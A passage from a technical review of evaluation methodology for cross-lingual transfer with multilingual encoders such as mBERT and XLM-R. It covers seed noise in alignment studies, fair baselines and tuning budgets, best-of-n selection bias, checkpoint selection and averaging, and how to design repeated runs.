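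| XLM-R large, no alignment | 80.4 ± 0.6 | 71.0 ± 1.4 | 82.6 ± 0.5 | 59.4 ± 0.8 |

The figures after "±" match the mean of the nine languages' standard deviations, not the standard deviation of the nine-language average.

### Losses, gains and the effect of a better encoder

L2 alignment lowered mBERT's average on all four tasks, though by no more than 0.6 points. With OPUS-100, the changes ranged from −0.1 to +0.2. Wu and Dredze counted a change as notable if it was larger than the baseline's "±" figure, so by their rule L2 alignment made no notable difference to mBERT. They concluded that the small improvements in earlier work probably depended on "the randomness during evaluation".

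Linear mapping produced both larger gains and larger losses. On named entities, it lowered mBERT's score by 4.0 points and XLM-R's by 12.3. In part-of-speech tagging, mBERT gained 1.2 points on average, or 1.8 with OPUS-100, but results varied widely by language. With the first source of text, Arabic rose from 60.3 to 73.6 percent and Hindi from 68.0 to 77.3, while Russian fell from 82.5 to 78.0. In parsing, Arabic rose from 28.8 to 44.1. Changes of this size are many times the seed noise.

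The two contrastive methods raised mBERT's scores on inference, part-of-speech tagging and parsing by 0.3 to 0.7 points with either source of text. On named entities, the changes ranged from −0.5 to +0.3. XLM-R's scores changed by at most 0.4 points.

Changing the encoder made more difference than alignment on most tasks. XLM-R base without alignment scored 6.3 points higher than mBERT on inference, 2.9 on part-of-speech tagging and 4.7 on parsing, but 1.3 points lower on named entities. XLM-R large scored 3.3 to 10.3 points higher than mBERT on all four tasks. Wu and Dredze therefore suggest that larger models and more raw text may be a better use of resources than alignment. Wu adds in the thesis that other researchers found the benefit of parallel text in pretraining to shrink as models grew, and that smaller models might still gain from it. Someone who has to use a particular encoder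 still needs to know whether alignment improves it.

### Was it the seeds?

Five languages appear in both the retest and Cao and colleagues' experiments. For these languages, the table compares how much L2 alignment changed mBERT's XNLI accuracy, in points. The column for 20,000 pairs comes from a model that Cao and colleagues aligned with more languages but less text.

| Language | Cao and colleagues, 250,000 pairs | Cao and colleagues, 20,000 pairs | Wu and Dredze, earlier collections | Wu and Dredze, OPUS-100 |
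|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | +2.7 | +2.1 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| Spanish | +1.0 | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| French | +1.1 | +0.2 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Arabic | not tested | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Chinese | not tested | +0.9 | −0.7 | +0.5 |
| Bulgarian | +4.7 | +2.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Greek | +4.4 | +1.1 | not tested | not tested |

Seed noise could easily account for the original gains in Spanish and French, but it is a poor explanation for the gain in German. In the retest, German accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 points without alignment and at most 1.0 with L2 alignment, so the difference between one run of each would have a standard deviation of at most about √(0.2² + 1.0²) = 1.0. The original gain was 2.7 times that. The original gains in Bulgarian and Greek were about four times the noise expected for a typical XNLI language, but the retest did not include either language.

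Something other than the seed probably contributed to the difference, since the two studies differed in several other ways. Cao and colleagues took their German, Spanish and French text from the proceedings of the European Parliament. Wu and Dredze call their first source "bitext used in previous works", but its German came from EU publications and its Spanish and French from United Nations documents. They also used at least four times as much text, a different penalty and different training settings. Cao and colleagues chose checkpoints by average development accuracy over all the languages, including the targets, whereas the retest used only English. No experiment tested these differences one at a time, so nobody can say how much of the lost gain was due to the seeds.

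The linear mapping results have a different problem, which is that the mapped models and the baseline also differ in architecture and training. Because the method needs fixed vectors, Wu and Dredze froze the encoder and trained four extra layers on top of it, while in the baseline they fine-tuned the whole encoder. They didn't report results for a frozen encoder without the mapping. The English scores give an idea of how much this matters. The mapping moves only the other languages' vectors, so any change in English must come from the different architecture and training. With mBERT, English fell by 1.5 points on inference and 1.3 on named entities, and with XLM-R it fell by 3.9 on named entities. The 4.0-point loss on named entities therefore can't be attributed entirely to alignment. Freezing the encoder might also have helped Arabic tagging, since a frozen encoder keeps what it learned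 about Arabic in pretraining.

### What five runs can miss

For a typical XNLI language, with seed noise of 0.8 points, the difference between two five-run means has a standard error of 0.8 × √(2/5) = 0.51. If a method really adds half a point, the measured gain would exceed two standard errors in only about one retest in six. The average over nine languages is probably less noisy, but the published figures don't show by how much.

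The contrastive results may be a case of this. On mBERT, all twelve comparisons outside named entities (two methods, two sources of text, three tasks) are positive. These comparisons are not independent, because all those on a task share the same five baseline runs, and an unlucky baseline would make every method look good. Still, a real gain of about half a point fits these numbers at least as well as no gain does. Wu and Dredze themselves write that their methods do as well as or better than no alignment on mBERT.

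The five seeds may also leave out some of the noise. Wu and Dredze describe five "evaluation runs" and don't say whether they repeated the alignment training, which took about 18 hours per model. If they aligned each encoder once and fine-tuned it five times, the standard deviations don't include variation between alignment runs.

In the retest on nine widely used languages, L2 alignment gave no consistent improvement, and any benefit from contrastive alignment was under a point on average. These results are too narrow to show that alignment doesn't work in general. Wu and Dredze's advice to use several tasks, parallel text of ordinary quality and several seeds applies whether or not alignment works.

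### Later studies with several seeds

In *The Impact of Cross-Lingual Adjustment of Contextual Word Representations on Zero-Shot Transfer*, Efimov, Boytsov and colleagues (2022) retested the method of Cao and colleagues and reproduced gains on inference in four languages. Named entity recognition and cross-lingual question answering also improved in three languages, although some of the question-answering gains were not statistically significant. Question answering within one language never improved and sometimes got worse. In *Multilingual BERT Post-Pretraining Alignment*, Pan, Hang and colleagues report a larger gain of 4.7 points over mBERT on XNLI. Their method also switches whole sentences between English and other languages during fine-tuning, so alignment may not account for the whole gain.

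The clearest gains come from a study with many more languages. In *Rethinking what Matters*, Nguyen, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) applied Wu and Dredze's strong contrastive loss to the average vector of each sentence, so they didn't need a word aligner. They aligned mBERT and XLM-R on up to 65 languages, 29 of them low-resource, and tested on three tasks with four seeds.

| Model | Part-of-speech | Inference | Named entities | Average |
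|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, no alignment | 62.2 | 53.1 | 52.2 | 55.8 |
| mBERT, aligned on 65 languages | 66.9 | 55.4 | 54.8 | 59.0 |
| XLM-R, no alignment | 66.0 | 58.6 | 51.1 | 58.6 |
| XLM-R, aligned on 65 languages | 69.1 | 59.4 | 57.1 | 61.9 |

Low-resource languages that the encoder had not seen in pretraining improved by up to 10 points, while languages with medium or high resources lost slightly. Much of the parallel text came from OPUS-100, which Wu and Dredze also used, so lower-quality text can't by itself explain why their gains were so small. A more likely reason is that all their target languages have plenty of text online and mBERT already handled them fairly well. The choice of languages for alignment also mattered. When Nguyen and colleagues aligned mBERT on ten randomly chosen medium-resource languages, its average score was 55.5, slightly below its score without alignment.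 With ten low-resource languages, the average was 57.5.

Some well-resourced languages can also gain from alignment. In one set of results in *AlignFreeze* (2025), Arabic rose from 51.7 ± 1.7 to 63.9 ± 0.5, far more than seed noise could produce. Afrikaans rose only from 85.5 ± 0.2 to 86.4 ± 0.3. Arabic had a much lower baseline, so alignment had more to correct.

How the model is fine-tuned after alignment also affects the result. In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) aligned XLM-R base on four language pairs, three of which included Kazakh. They used every combination of a sentence-level loss, a word-level loss and ordinary pretraining on masked words, which gave seven versions per pair. They then trained each version on English part-of-speech tagging and topic classification with three seeds.

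When they fine-tuned the whole encoder, alignment changed average accuracy by −4 to +4 points, and many of the changes were no larger than their standard deviations. When they froze the encoder and trained only the task layer, the changes ranged from −20 to +15 points. But the best results with a frozen encoder roughly matched full fine-tuning without alignment, with 87 percent against 88 on classification and 73 against 72 on tagging. A large gain over a weak baseline may therefore add little to the best score available.

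Veitsman and colleagues think that full fine-tuning can undo the alignment. They compared the weight changes that would reduce the alignment loss with those that would reduce the task loss, and found them nearly unrelated or even opposed in part-of-speech tagging, but more compatible in classification. Efimov and colleagues likewise found that mBERT lost some of its alignment through fine-tuning. This could explain why better-matched vectors so often don't improve transfer. However, Veitsman and colleagues trained only one aligned model for each combination of language pair and loss, 28 in total, so their three seeds cover only the fine-tuning. A difference of two or three points between two losses could still be due to random variation in the alignment runs.

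All these results are for encoders. Nguyen and colleagues also tried their method on Llama 3.1 8B, a model that generates text, and report that it does not carry over in any simple way.

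## Giving every method the same data, tuning and choice of checkpoint

Training with more seeds reduces random error, but it doesn't correct an unfair comparison. Suppose a researcher tries twenty learning rates for her new method and only one for the baseline, and the extra tuning adds 2 points to its score. Even if the method itself contributes nothing, she will measure a gain of about 2 points, and increasing the runs of each from five to five hundred will only shrink the standard error. The two alignment studies had a similar problem, since they differed in more than their seeds.

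A gain can be attributed to a method only if the method and its baseline had the same base model, training data, tuning budget, number of attempts and rule for choosing the final checkpoint.

### Base model, implementation and training data

The base model is the easiest of these to check. A new method on XLM-R can't be compared with an old one on mBERT, because XLM-R scores higher on most tasks even without the new method.

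Differences in implementation are harder to see. To use translate-train for named entities, a researcher must copy each label from the English word to its counterpart in the translation, usually with a word aligner. Ebing and Glavaš (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Word Alignment Details*, studied three small decisions in this step: how to map labels between groups of words, which badly mapped sentences to discard, and how to split the translations into words. Transfer scores are sensitive to these decisions, so two baselines both called "translate-train" may perform differently.

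The make-up of the training batches can also matter. Gradient surgery is a few-shot method that adjusts the weight updates when those from different languages conflict. In *Free Lunch*, Schmidt and colleagues compared it with plain fine-tuning, using batches that contained every target language equally. Across four tasks and five few-shot sample sizes, gradient surgery changed the average score by at most 0.5 points in either direction. They believe the original paper found gains because its small batches combined English with only one to three target languages, and gradient surgery compensated for the imbalance. Their replication isn't exact, because it left out one setting that the original paper had tuned.

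Unequal training data can also produce an apparent benefit. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2025), in *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense*, asked whether fine-tuning on many languages helps a model transfer to new ones. In their main task, the model had to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. "Date", for example, has different meanings in "The couple went for a date" and "He marked this date on my calendar".

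When trained on all the available data, the multilingual version of XLM-R did best on XL, one of four collections of test sets, while some models trained on a single language matched or beat it on the other three. But the multilingual model had 122,400 training examples, against 54,700 for German, 46,100 for French and 15,100 for English. When Goworek and Dubossarsky cut every training set to 8,750 examples, the multilingual model lost between 2.7 and 5.0 points on the four collections. The English model changed by between −1.5 and +1.2 points and became the best on most of them.

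The multilingual model had a second advantage, because its training data included most of the test languages. To remove this advantage, they trained new multilingual models, each without the language it was tested on. The table gives XLM-R's accuracies with equal amounts of data. MCL is another collection of test sets. A dash marks a model trained on the test language.

| Test set | Many languages, test language left out | English only | German only | French only |
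|---|---|---|---|---|
| German (XL) | 67.6 | 69.3 | – | 68.6 |
| French (MCL) | 79.0 | 84.1 | 77.0 | – |
| French (XL) | 65.3 | 65.6 | 63.8 | – |
| English (MCL) | 82.9 | – | 78.3 | 77.0 |
| English (XL) | 68.7 | – | 60.6 | 63.0 |
| Hindi | 76.6 | 79.9 | 74.7 | 59.3 |
| Chinese (MCL) | 78.3 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 71.2 |
| Chinese (XL) | 72.2 | 76.2 | 67.5 | 66.9 |

The English model beat the multilingual one on all six test sets where the comparison is fair, although two of the gaps are only 0.1 and 0.3 points. The study's error bars show variation between languages, not between seeds, so gaps that small may be noise. But the multilingual model beat the German and French models in 12 of 13 comparisons. The results show that good transfer doesn't require training on many languages, but they don't show that the choice of training languages is unimportant. Goworek and Dubossarsky suggest that the English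 examples are of higher quality. If so, that is another difference that using equal numbers of examples doesn't remove.

Equal data is the right condition for testing whether using a variety of languages helps. Someone who only wants the best model should use all the data, and Goworek and Dubossarsky agree that more examples clearly improve transfer.

### Tuning budget

Researchers have proposed many variants of LoRA, a popular way to fine-tune large language models by training a small set of added weights. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compares ten LoRA methods with thorough tuning and concludes that poorly chosen learning rates give "a false sense of LoRA advancements". Plain LoRA often matched or beat the variants.

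*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) shows how this can happen. Plain LoRA's average score rose from 54.22 at a learning rate of 0.000001 to 90.75 at 0.0005. Some variants did better than plain LoRA at low learning rates, but their advantage shrank as plain LoRA approached its best setting. One of them, LoRA+, trains part of the added weights at 16 times the base learning rate, so comparing it with plain LoRA at the same low base rate would favour LoRA+. It is fairer to give each method the same number of trials, over a range wide enough to include its best setting.

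Learning rates have large effects in cross-lingual transfer too. Schmidt, Vulić and Glavaš (2023), in *One For All & All For One*, fine-tuned XLM-R large on English with 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size and three seeds each, or 63 runs per task. On natural language inference, with a training batch size of 16, the average accuracy over the target languages was 77.2 percent at the lowest learning rate and 67.9 percent at the highest. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.6 points at any learning rate, so an untuned baseline could lose far more accuracy than seed noise explains.

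Equal tuning budgets don't fully solve the problem, because a researcher doing strict zero-shot transfer has only source-language data to tune on. In named entity recognition, the setting with the best English development score (86.0 F1) reached 41.0 in the target languages, while another setting scored 81.9 in English but 45.9 in the target languages. With the same tuning budget, one method could therefore end up with settings much better suited to the target languages than the other's.

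### Setting a best run against an average

The more runs a researcher trains, the higher the best of them is likely to be. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, calculate by how much. Let F(x) be the probability that one run scores at most x. The best of n independent runs scores at most x only if all of them do, and the probability of that is F(x)ⁿ. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean of the best score works out as

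E[best of n] = μ + σ · eₙ

where eₙ is the average maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For five runs it is 1.16, and for ten it is 1.54. The table converts it into points for the seed noise of mBERT on a typical XNLI language (0.8) and on named entities (1.3).

| Runs | eₙ | Excess over the mean, σ = 0.8 | Excess over the mean, σ = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
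| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

A paper that compares the best of ten runs of a new method with the average of an equally good baseline will report a gain of 1.2 points on XNLI, on average. Comparing the best of five runs with a single baseline run isn't much better. Each of the six runs is equally likely to score highest, so the new method wins five times out of six.

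The exact figures assume a normal distribution, but the bias is upward even without that assumption. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of AI leaderboards, proves that the best of two or more scores exceeds the mean on average whenever the scores vary.

Taking the best of the same number of runs from each method is fair only if the methods are equally noisy. With ten runs each and equal means, the best run of a method with σ = 1.3 would beat the best run of one with σ = 0.8 by 1.54 × 0.5 = 0.8 points on average.

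These figures apply when researchers choose the best run by the same score that they report. If they choose it on development data and report its test score, the bias is smaller:

E[test score of the chosen run] = μ_test + ρ · σ_test · eₙ

Here ρ is the correlation between development and test scores across runs. Bajgar and colleagues found rank correlations of only 0.10 and 0.18 for two networks when only the random choices varied. With ρ = 0.2 and σ = 0.8, choosing the best of five runs adds only 0.2 points. When Bajgar and colleagues also varied the settings of one network, the correlation rose to 0.83, and the average test score of the chosen run rose from 61.3 percent with one run to 63.3 with five and 63.5 with twenty. A comparison should therefore include the number of settings a researcher tried as well as the number of seeds.

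A low correlation makes the bias smaller, but selection then doesn't remove luck from the test score. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, compared a tagging network with itself on seven English and German tasks. They trained 100,000 copies per task, split them into two groups, and repeatedly picked the best of 50 from each group on development data. A significance test with a 5 percent threshold found a difference between the two selected copies in 9 to 29 percent of cases. On English named entities, the rate was 31 percent for single runs, 22 percent for the best of 50, and about 21 percent for the best of 100.

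There is one good reason to report a best run. Someone who deploys a model may train several and keep the best, so the average would understate what she gets. For this case, Bajgar and colleagues propose estimating the expected best of n from a larger number of runs, m. If the runs are in order from worst to best on development data and xⱼ is the test score of the j-th, the estimate is

Σⱼ [ (j/m)ⁿ − ((j − 1)/m)ⁿ ] · xⱼ

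If development data ranks the five invented Swahili scores used earlier (48.2, 49.0, 49.7, 50.5 and 51.1) in the same order, their weights for n = 2 are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25. The expected best of two is then 50.3, compared with a mean of 49.7.

Estimating this well takes more than n runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) points out that training n models and keeping the best is itself a random procedure, so n runs give only one draw from it. The choice of estimator also matters. In simulations, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) found that two of three estimators gave values too low on average.

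### Can English data pick a checkpoint?

A researcher also has to choose a checkpoint from each run. She can take the last one or the one with the best score on English development data (source-language selection). Oracle selection uses development data in the target language, which breaks the rules of strict zero-shot transfer.

The checkpoint pairs that Keung and colleagues used as evidence of forgetting also show whether English development scores are useful for choosing a checkpoint. They randomly drew pairs whose target-language test accuracy differed by at least 0.5 points and counted how often the English development score changed in the same direction. If the English score carried no information, this would happen about half the time. They then repeated the count with target-language development data. The table gives some of the results.

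| Test set | Agreement with English development data | Agreement with target-language development data |
|---|---|---|
| MLDoc, Spanish | 59% | 92% |
| MLDoc, French | 57% | 97% |
| MLDoc, Chinese | 50% | 95% |
| MLDoc, Japanese | 42% | 98% |
| XNLI, French | 88% | 87% |
| XNLI, Spanish | 76% | 78% |
| XNLI, Thai | 56% | 93% |
| XNLI, Swahili | 44% | 87% |
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 42% | 93% |
| XNLI, Turkish | 35% | 85% |

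On XNLI, English data predicts score changes in French and Spanish just as well as data in those languages does. For Turkish, its predictions are worse than chance, so the checkpoint with the higher English score would usually be the wrong choice. Keung and colleagues think agreement is generally higher on XNLI than on MLDoc because the XNLI test sets are translations of the same English items.

The test measures how often English data favours the wrong checkpoint, but not how much this lowers the score. Chen and Ritter's experiments give some indication, although these involved choosing between separately trained models instead of checkpoints from one run. English development data tended to select models only slightly better than average. Selecting with full target-language development sets instead improved results by an average of 1.0 points in part-of-speech tagging, 1.2 in question answering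 and 3.6 in relation extraction (identifying how two entities in a text are related). In named entity recognition for eight low-resource languages, the average improvement was 7.1 points, largely because of Maori, where F1 rose from 28.2 to 55.6.

Chen and Ritter also proposed a selection rule that needs no labels in the target language. They ran each fine-tuned model on unlabelled text and recorded its internal vectors. They then used labelled data from other languages to train a second network to predict from these vectors which of two models would do better in a given language. This rule achieved much of the oracle's improvement: 0.9 points in tagging, 1.1 in question answering, 3.3 in relation extraction and 4.7 in the low-resource languages. It requires many trained models and labelled data in several languages, which is a lot to add to an ordinary comparison of two methods.

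### The dispute over oracle scores

Because English data is such a poor guide, Keung and colleagues recommend reporting oracle scores next to the ordinary zero-shot scores. The model still trains only on English, and the researcher uses target-language data only to avoid bad checkpoints, not to tune the learning rate or other settings. In their view, oracle scores are an upper limit on zero-shot accuracy and are more consistent between papers.

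Wu and Dredze disagree and argue that researchers should report how much test scores vary over several seeds, as is common in work on few-shot learning. This measures the noise and leaves it in the result, whereas oracle selection is meant to remove some of it.

In *Free Lunch*, Schmidt and colleagues argue that oracle scores overstate what zero-shot transfer can achieve, since a user with no labelled target data couldn't choose those checkpoints. They fine-tuned XLM-R base on English with five seeds and compared several rules for choosing a checkpoint. The table gives the mean over the target languages and the standard deviation over seeds. The last two rows are for averaged models, described below.

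| Rule | Inference | Question answering | Named entities | Part-of-speech tagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | 61.8 ± 0.3 | 54.2 ± 0.7 | 47.1 ± 0.9 | 68.1 ± 0.5 |
| Source-language selection | 61.9 ± 0.3 | 54.8 ± 1.0 | 47.4 ± 1.1 | 68.1 ± 0.6 |
| Oracle selection | 62.3 ± 0.2 | 56.5 ± 0.5 | 51.0 ± 1.4 | 68.8 ± 0.5 |
| Average of one run's checkpoints | 62.8 ± 0.1 | 54.9 ± 0.2 | 49.3 ± 0.9 | 68.0 ± 0.4 |
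| Average over five runs | 63.5 ± 0.2 | 54.3 ± 0.5 | 50.0 ± 0.2 | 68.0 ± 0.4 |

For named entities, oracle selection scored 3.6 points higher than source-language selection with the same method. If one paper chose checkpoints with the oracle and another with English data, this difference would look like an improvement in the method. This is a practical problem because, according to Keung and colleagues, the paper that introduced XLM-R chose its checkpoints using the development sets of all languages together.

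Part of the oracle's advantage comes from choosing a different checkpoint for each language, so its average score may not come from any single model. If labelled target data were available, it would be better used for training than for choosing checkpoints. In the few-shot experiments on named entities, training with 50 examples per language and using the oracle gave 77.3 F1, while training with 100 and taking the last checkpoint gave 78.9.

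The table also only partly supports the idea that oracle scores are more consistent. The standard deviation halved for question answering but rose from 1.1 to 1.4 for named entities. Oracle selection may also favour the wrong method, because it takes the highest point of each run. A method whose target accuracy swings widely during training can gain more from this than a steady method with the same average.

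Wu and Dredze's approach is therefore the better basis for comparing methods, provided that all methods use the same selection rule. Oracle scores are still useful as a separate result. If a method has a high oracle score and a low ordinary one, good checkpoints exist, but selecting on English data doesn't find them.

### Averaging checkpoints and runs

Schmidt and colleagues propose to avoid the choice by averaging the weights of all checkpoints. If θⱼ is the set of weights at checkpoint j and a run has k checkpoints, the averaged model is

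θ̄ = (1/k) · Σⱼ θⱼ

This is checkpoint averaging. It produces one model of the usual size and needs no development data or extra training. For R runs, the same can be done with the averaged models θ̄ⁱ of each run i:

θ̄_runs = (1/R) · Σᵢ θ̄ⁱ

Run averaging fails if each run starts with its own random task head, because the heads' weights don't correspond across runs. Schmidt and colleagues trained one run normally, copied its finished task head into the other runs, and kept it frozen while retraining the encoder. Few-shot transfer didn't need this step because all runs started from the same model, already fine-tuned on English.

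Checkpoint averaging beat source-language selection by 0.9 points on inference and 1.9 on named entities, but made no real difference to question answering or tagging. The question-answering dataset has only 3,696 English training examples, and including early checkpoints that haven't learned the task well can make the averaged model worse. Averaging over five runs improved inference and named entities further, and reduced the standard deviation for named entities to 0.2.

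In *One For All & All For One*, Schmidt and colleagues extended the idea to runs with different learning rates and batch sizes. They drew up to ten runs at random from their 63 and averaged all the runs drawn so far:

θ̄ᵣ = (1/r) · Σᵢ θᵢ, for i = 1 to r

They call this accumulative averaging. The alternative was ordinary tuning, which keeps the single run with the best English development score. They repeated the draw ten times. The accumulative average in the table combines runs whose checkpoints had already been averaged.

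| Task | One random run | Best of ten by English data | Accumulative average of ten | Best of ten by target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 76.5 | 77.6 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| Question answering | 71.9 | 71.7 | 74.2 | 73.9 |
| Named entities | 41.1 | 39.9 | 48.4 | 49.9 |

Tuning on English data slightly improved inference scores but lowered the named-entity score from 41.1 with one run to 39.9 with ten. Averaging the same number of runs came close to the oracle on all three tasks without using target labels.

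One of the 63 inference models matched the XNLI result in the original XLM-R paper. It scored about 1 point higher than all the others but ranked third on English development data, so a researcher following the zero-shot rules would not have chosen it. The published figure may have come from a lucky run, or from the use of target-language development data, which could have identified such a run. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, a fair rerun of the baseline would probably fall short of the published figure, and a new method could score below that figure without being worse than the baseline.

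### What an averaged model measures

A comparison of averaged models measures how well each method works with averaging rather than on its own, and methods may benefit from averaging by different amounts. Suppose a new training method raises scores by making runs more stable. Averaging also stabilises the baseline, so the method's advantage could shrink or disappear. That result is relevant to someone who would use averaging anyway, but it understates the method's value for someone who trains one ordinary model.

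In *Free Lunch*, for example, Schmidt and colleagues conclude that gradient surgery does worse than checkpoint averaging, but they averaged checkpoints only for plain fine-tuning. Their comparison of gradient surgery with plain fine-tuning at the last checkpoint is fairer, and it found the two about equal. Neither averaging study tests whether averaging changes the ranking of several transfer methods.

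The standard deviations in the accumulative experiments on inference and question answering also leave out seed noise from the task head, because every run used the head from a single initial run. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge in *Free Lunch* that they would ideally average out this noise too.

Averaging checkpoints within a run avoids these complications with the head and takes almost no extra compute, so it is a reasonable default when researchers apply it to every method. Each run still gives one score, so they need several runs to measure the noise. Averaging the weights of all their runs into one model would give them only one score.

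### Few-shot transfer and the choice of examples

A fair comparison of few-shot transfer methods also gives every method the same labelled target examples. In *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Crosslingual Transfer*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2020) compared the effect of changing these examples with the effect of changing the seed. They took mBERT fine-tuned on English and trained it further on one example per class, using four Spanish news stories from MLDoc or five German product reviews. They ran this with 40 seeds on a fixed set of examples, then with 40 different sets of examples and a fixed seed.

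Changing the seed moved development accuracy by 1 to 2 points, while changing the examples moved it by up to about 6 points for the German reviews and 10 for the Spanish news. So if two papers each draw their own examples, the difference between their scores may depend more on the examples than on the methods.

The size of the effect depends on the task and language. With one example per class, the standard deviation over the 40 sets was 4.3 points for Russian news stories but only 0.4 for German inference. More examples usually reduce it. With eight per class, it fell to 1.2 for Russian news but rose slightly for Japanese news, from 1.6 to 1.7.

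Zhao and colleagues therefore published their sets of examples and recommend that everyone use them. In their experiments on German reviews with one example per class, fine-tuning the whole model scored 51.50 ± 1.58, and training only the top layers scored 51.18 ± 1.13. If each method had used a single set of its own, the difference between their scores would have had a standard deviation of √(1.58² + 1.13²) = 1.9 points, six times the 0.32-point gap. When both methods use the same sets, an unusually helpful set tends to raise both scores, so much of this variation cancels out.

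A single fixed set would make the comparison fair but narrow, because one method might suit those examples better. Zhao and colleagues used all 40 sets for this reason, though with only one seed. They encourage others to report the variation across both sets and seeds.

Their own experiments also used target-language development data to decide when to stop training. The stopping point matters with so few examples. In about 32 percent of the one-example sets for named entities, the best model came after the first pass through the data, and further training made it worse. A user with only those few examples would have no separate data to detect this. Two few-shot results that use the same examples are therefore still not comparable if one researcher used a large target-language development set to decide when to stop and the other had to choose a stopping point in advance.

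## Deciding what to vary and how many runs to train

A standard deviation between runs covers only what changed between them. Wu and Dredze changed the seed and kept the training data fixed, so their figures leave out any variation that comes from the data. A researcher therefore has to decide what should differ between runs before deciding how many to train.

### Is it enough to change the seed?

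Bethard (2022) argues in *We need to talk about random seeds* that researchers should treat the seed as a setting of the training procedure, like the learning rate. He took 85 articles containing the phrases "random seed" and "neural network" from the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research, and sorted them by how they used the seed.

| Use of the seed | What the researcher does | Bethard's verdict | Articles |
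|---|---|---|---|
| Model selection | trains with several seeds and keeps the model with the best development score | safe | 12 |
| Ensemble | trains with several seeds and lets the models vote | safe | 13 |
| Sensitivity analysis | measures how much the score depends on the seed | safe | 12 |
| Single fixed seed | uses one seed throughout, for consistency or replicability | risky | 24 |
| Performance comparison | compares methods by distributions of scores in which only the seed varies | risky | 24 |

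By this count, 48 of the 85 articles contain a risky use of random seeds. Bethard thinks the true share is higher, because the search missed articles that never mention a seed, and those probably used a single fixed one.

He gives two reasons against using a single fixed seed. It doesn't guarantee the same result on another machine, and an untuned seed will usually give a lower score than the method could reach. The second reason is weaker in zero-shot transfer, where English development data is often a poor guide for tuning the seed. The bigger problem for comparing methods is that one seed gives only one draw from each method's distribution of scores.

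Bethard also objects to comparing seed distributions, which is what most of the seed studies described so far do. His reason depends on the researcher's goal. If she wants the best model each method can produce, the scores of the seeds she would discard are irrelevant. Bethard advises her to tune the seed along with the other settings, then compare the two best models on many resampled versions of the test set. If she wants to compare all the models that the two methods can produce, changing only the seed covers a small and biased part of them, so he advises drawing every setting at random, including the seed.

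A weakness of the advice for the first goal is that the result of comparing two trained models still depends on the luck of the chosen runs, as it did when Reimers and Gurevych compared a network with itself. Bajgar and colleagues add that "best model" has no definite meaning unless the researcher reports how many runs she chose it from.

The advice for the second goal is sound, but not everyone has that goal. Someone who plans to use a method with its published settings wants to know how it performs with those settings, and the distribution of its scores over seeds shows that.

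*Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research* (Ulmer, Bassignana and colleagues, 2022) recommends training each model from several initialisations to get a distribution with enough scores for a statistical test. Its minimum requirements include reporting the mean and standard deviation over several runs. Many papers report only the mean. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) identifies 415 papers that address randomness in training with few labels, of which 254 only recognise the problem, typically by reporting one combined score from several runs without analysing the spread.

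### Varying the data and the tuning as well

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) propose varying as much as possible at once. They measured each source of variation separately on five tasks: two with images, two with English text, and one in which the model predicts which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. For each source of randomness in training, they did 200 runs in which only that source changed.

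Redrawing the training and test data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the training examples. Bouthillier and colleagues also repeated the automatic tuning 20 times with each of several search methods, allowing up to 200 trials each time. Differences in the settings it chose caused about as much variance, on average, as changing the initial weights.

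Anything that stays fixed across runs affects all of them in the same way. If the tuning happened to pick a slightly poor learning rate, every run with that rate will score too low, and averaging won't remove the error. For k runs that share some choices, the variance of their mean is

Var(mean) = v/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρ · v

where v is the variance of a single run and ρ is the correlation between runs that comes from the shared choices. With independent runs, ρ is 0 and the variance shrinks towards zero as k grows. With v = 1 and ρ = 0.2, it is 0.36 for five runs and 0.21 for a hundred, so a hundred such runs are worth about five independent ones.

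In the experiments, changing only the initial weights was a poor way to estimate a method's performance. Even on the task where it worked best, the mean of many such runs was only about as precise as the mean of two fully independent runs. Changing everything except the tuning gave a mean as precise as that of 2 to 100 independent runs, depending on the task. A hundred runs of this kind took 21 hours, no longer than a hundred that changed only the weights. Repeating the tuning for every run took 1,070 hours.

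These proportions may not hold for cross-lingual transfer. All five tasks used the same kind of data for training and testing, while in transfer, changing the seed shifts scores in some target languages far more than in English. Redrawing the test data is also awkward on a benchmark such as XNLI, because results on a new test set can't be compared with published ones. The limited size of the test sets could account for much of the variance from the data, and a researcher can estimate that part without extra training.

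The table shows which question each design answers.

| What differs between runs | Question about methods A and B |
|---|---|
| Nothing (one trained model each, with the test set resampled) | Is this copy of A better than this copy of B? |
| The seed | Does A beat B on average with these settings? |
| The seed and the settings, both drawn at random | Does A beat B on average over the whole range of settings? |
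| The seed, the data split and a fresh round of tuning | Does A beat B for someone starting from scratch with similar data? |

Bouthillier and colleagues note that their framework doesn't apply to models researchers can't retrain, such as those sold through an online service. For these models, only the test data can vary, as in the top row.

For zero-shot transfer, a practical compromise is to tune both methods once with the same budget, keep the benchmark's test sets fixed, and give each run its own initial weights, data order and dropout masks. In few-shot transfer, each run should also get its own set of few-shot examples.

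### How large a difference is worth finding

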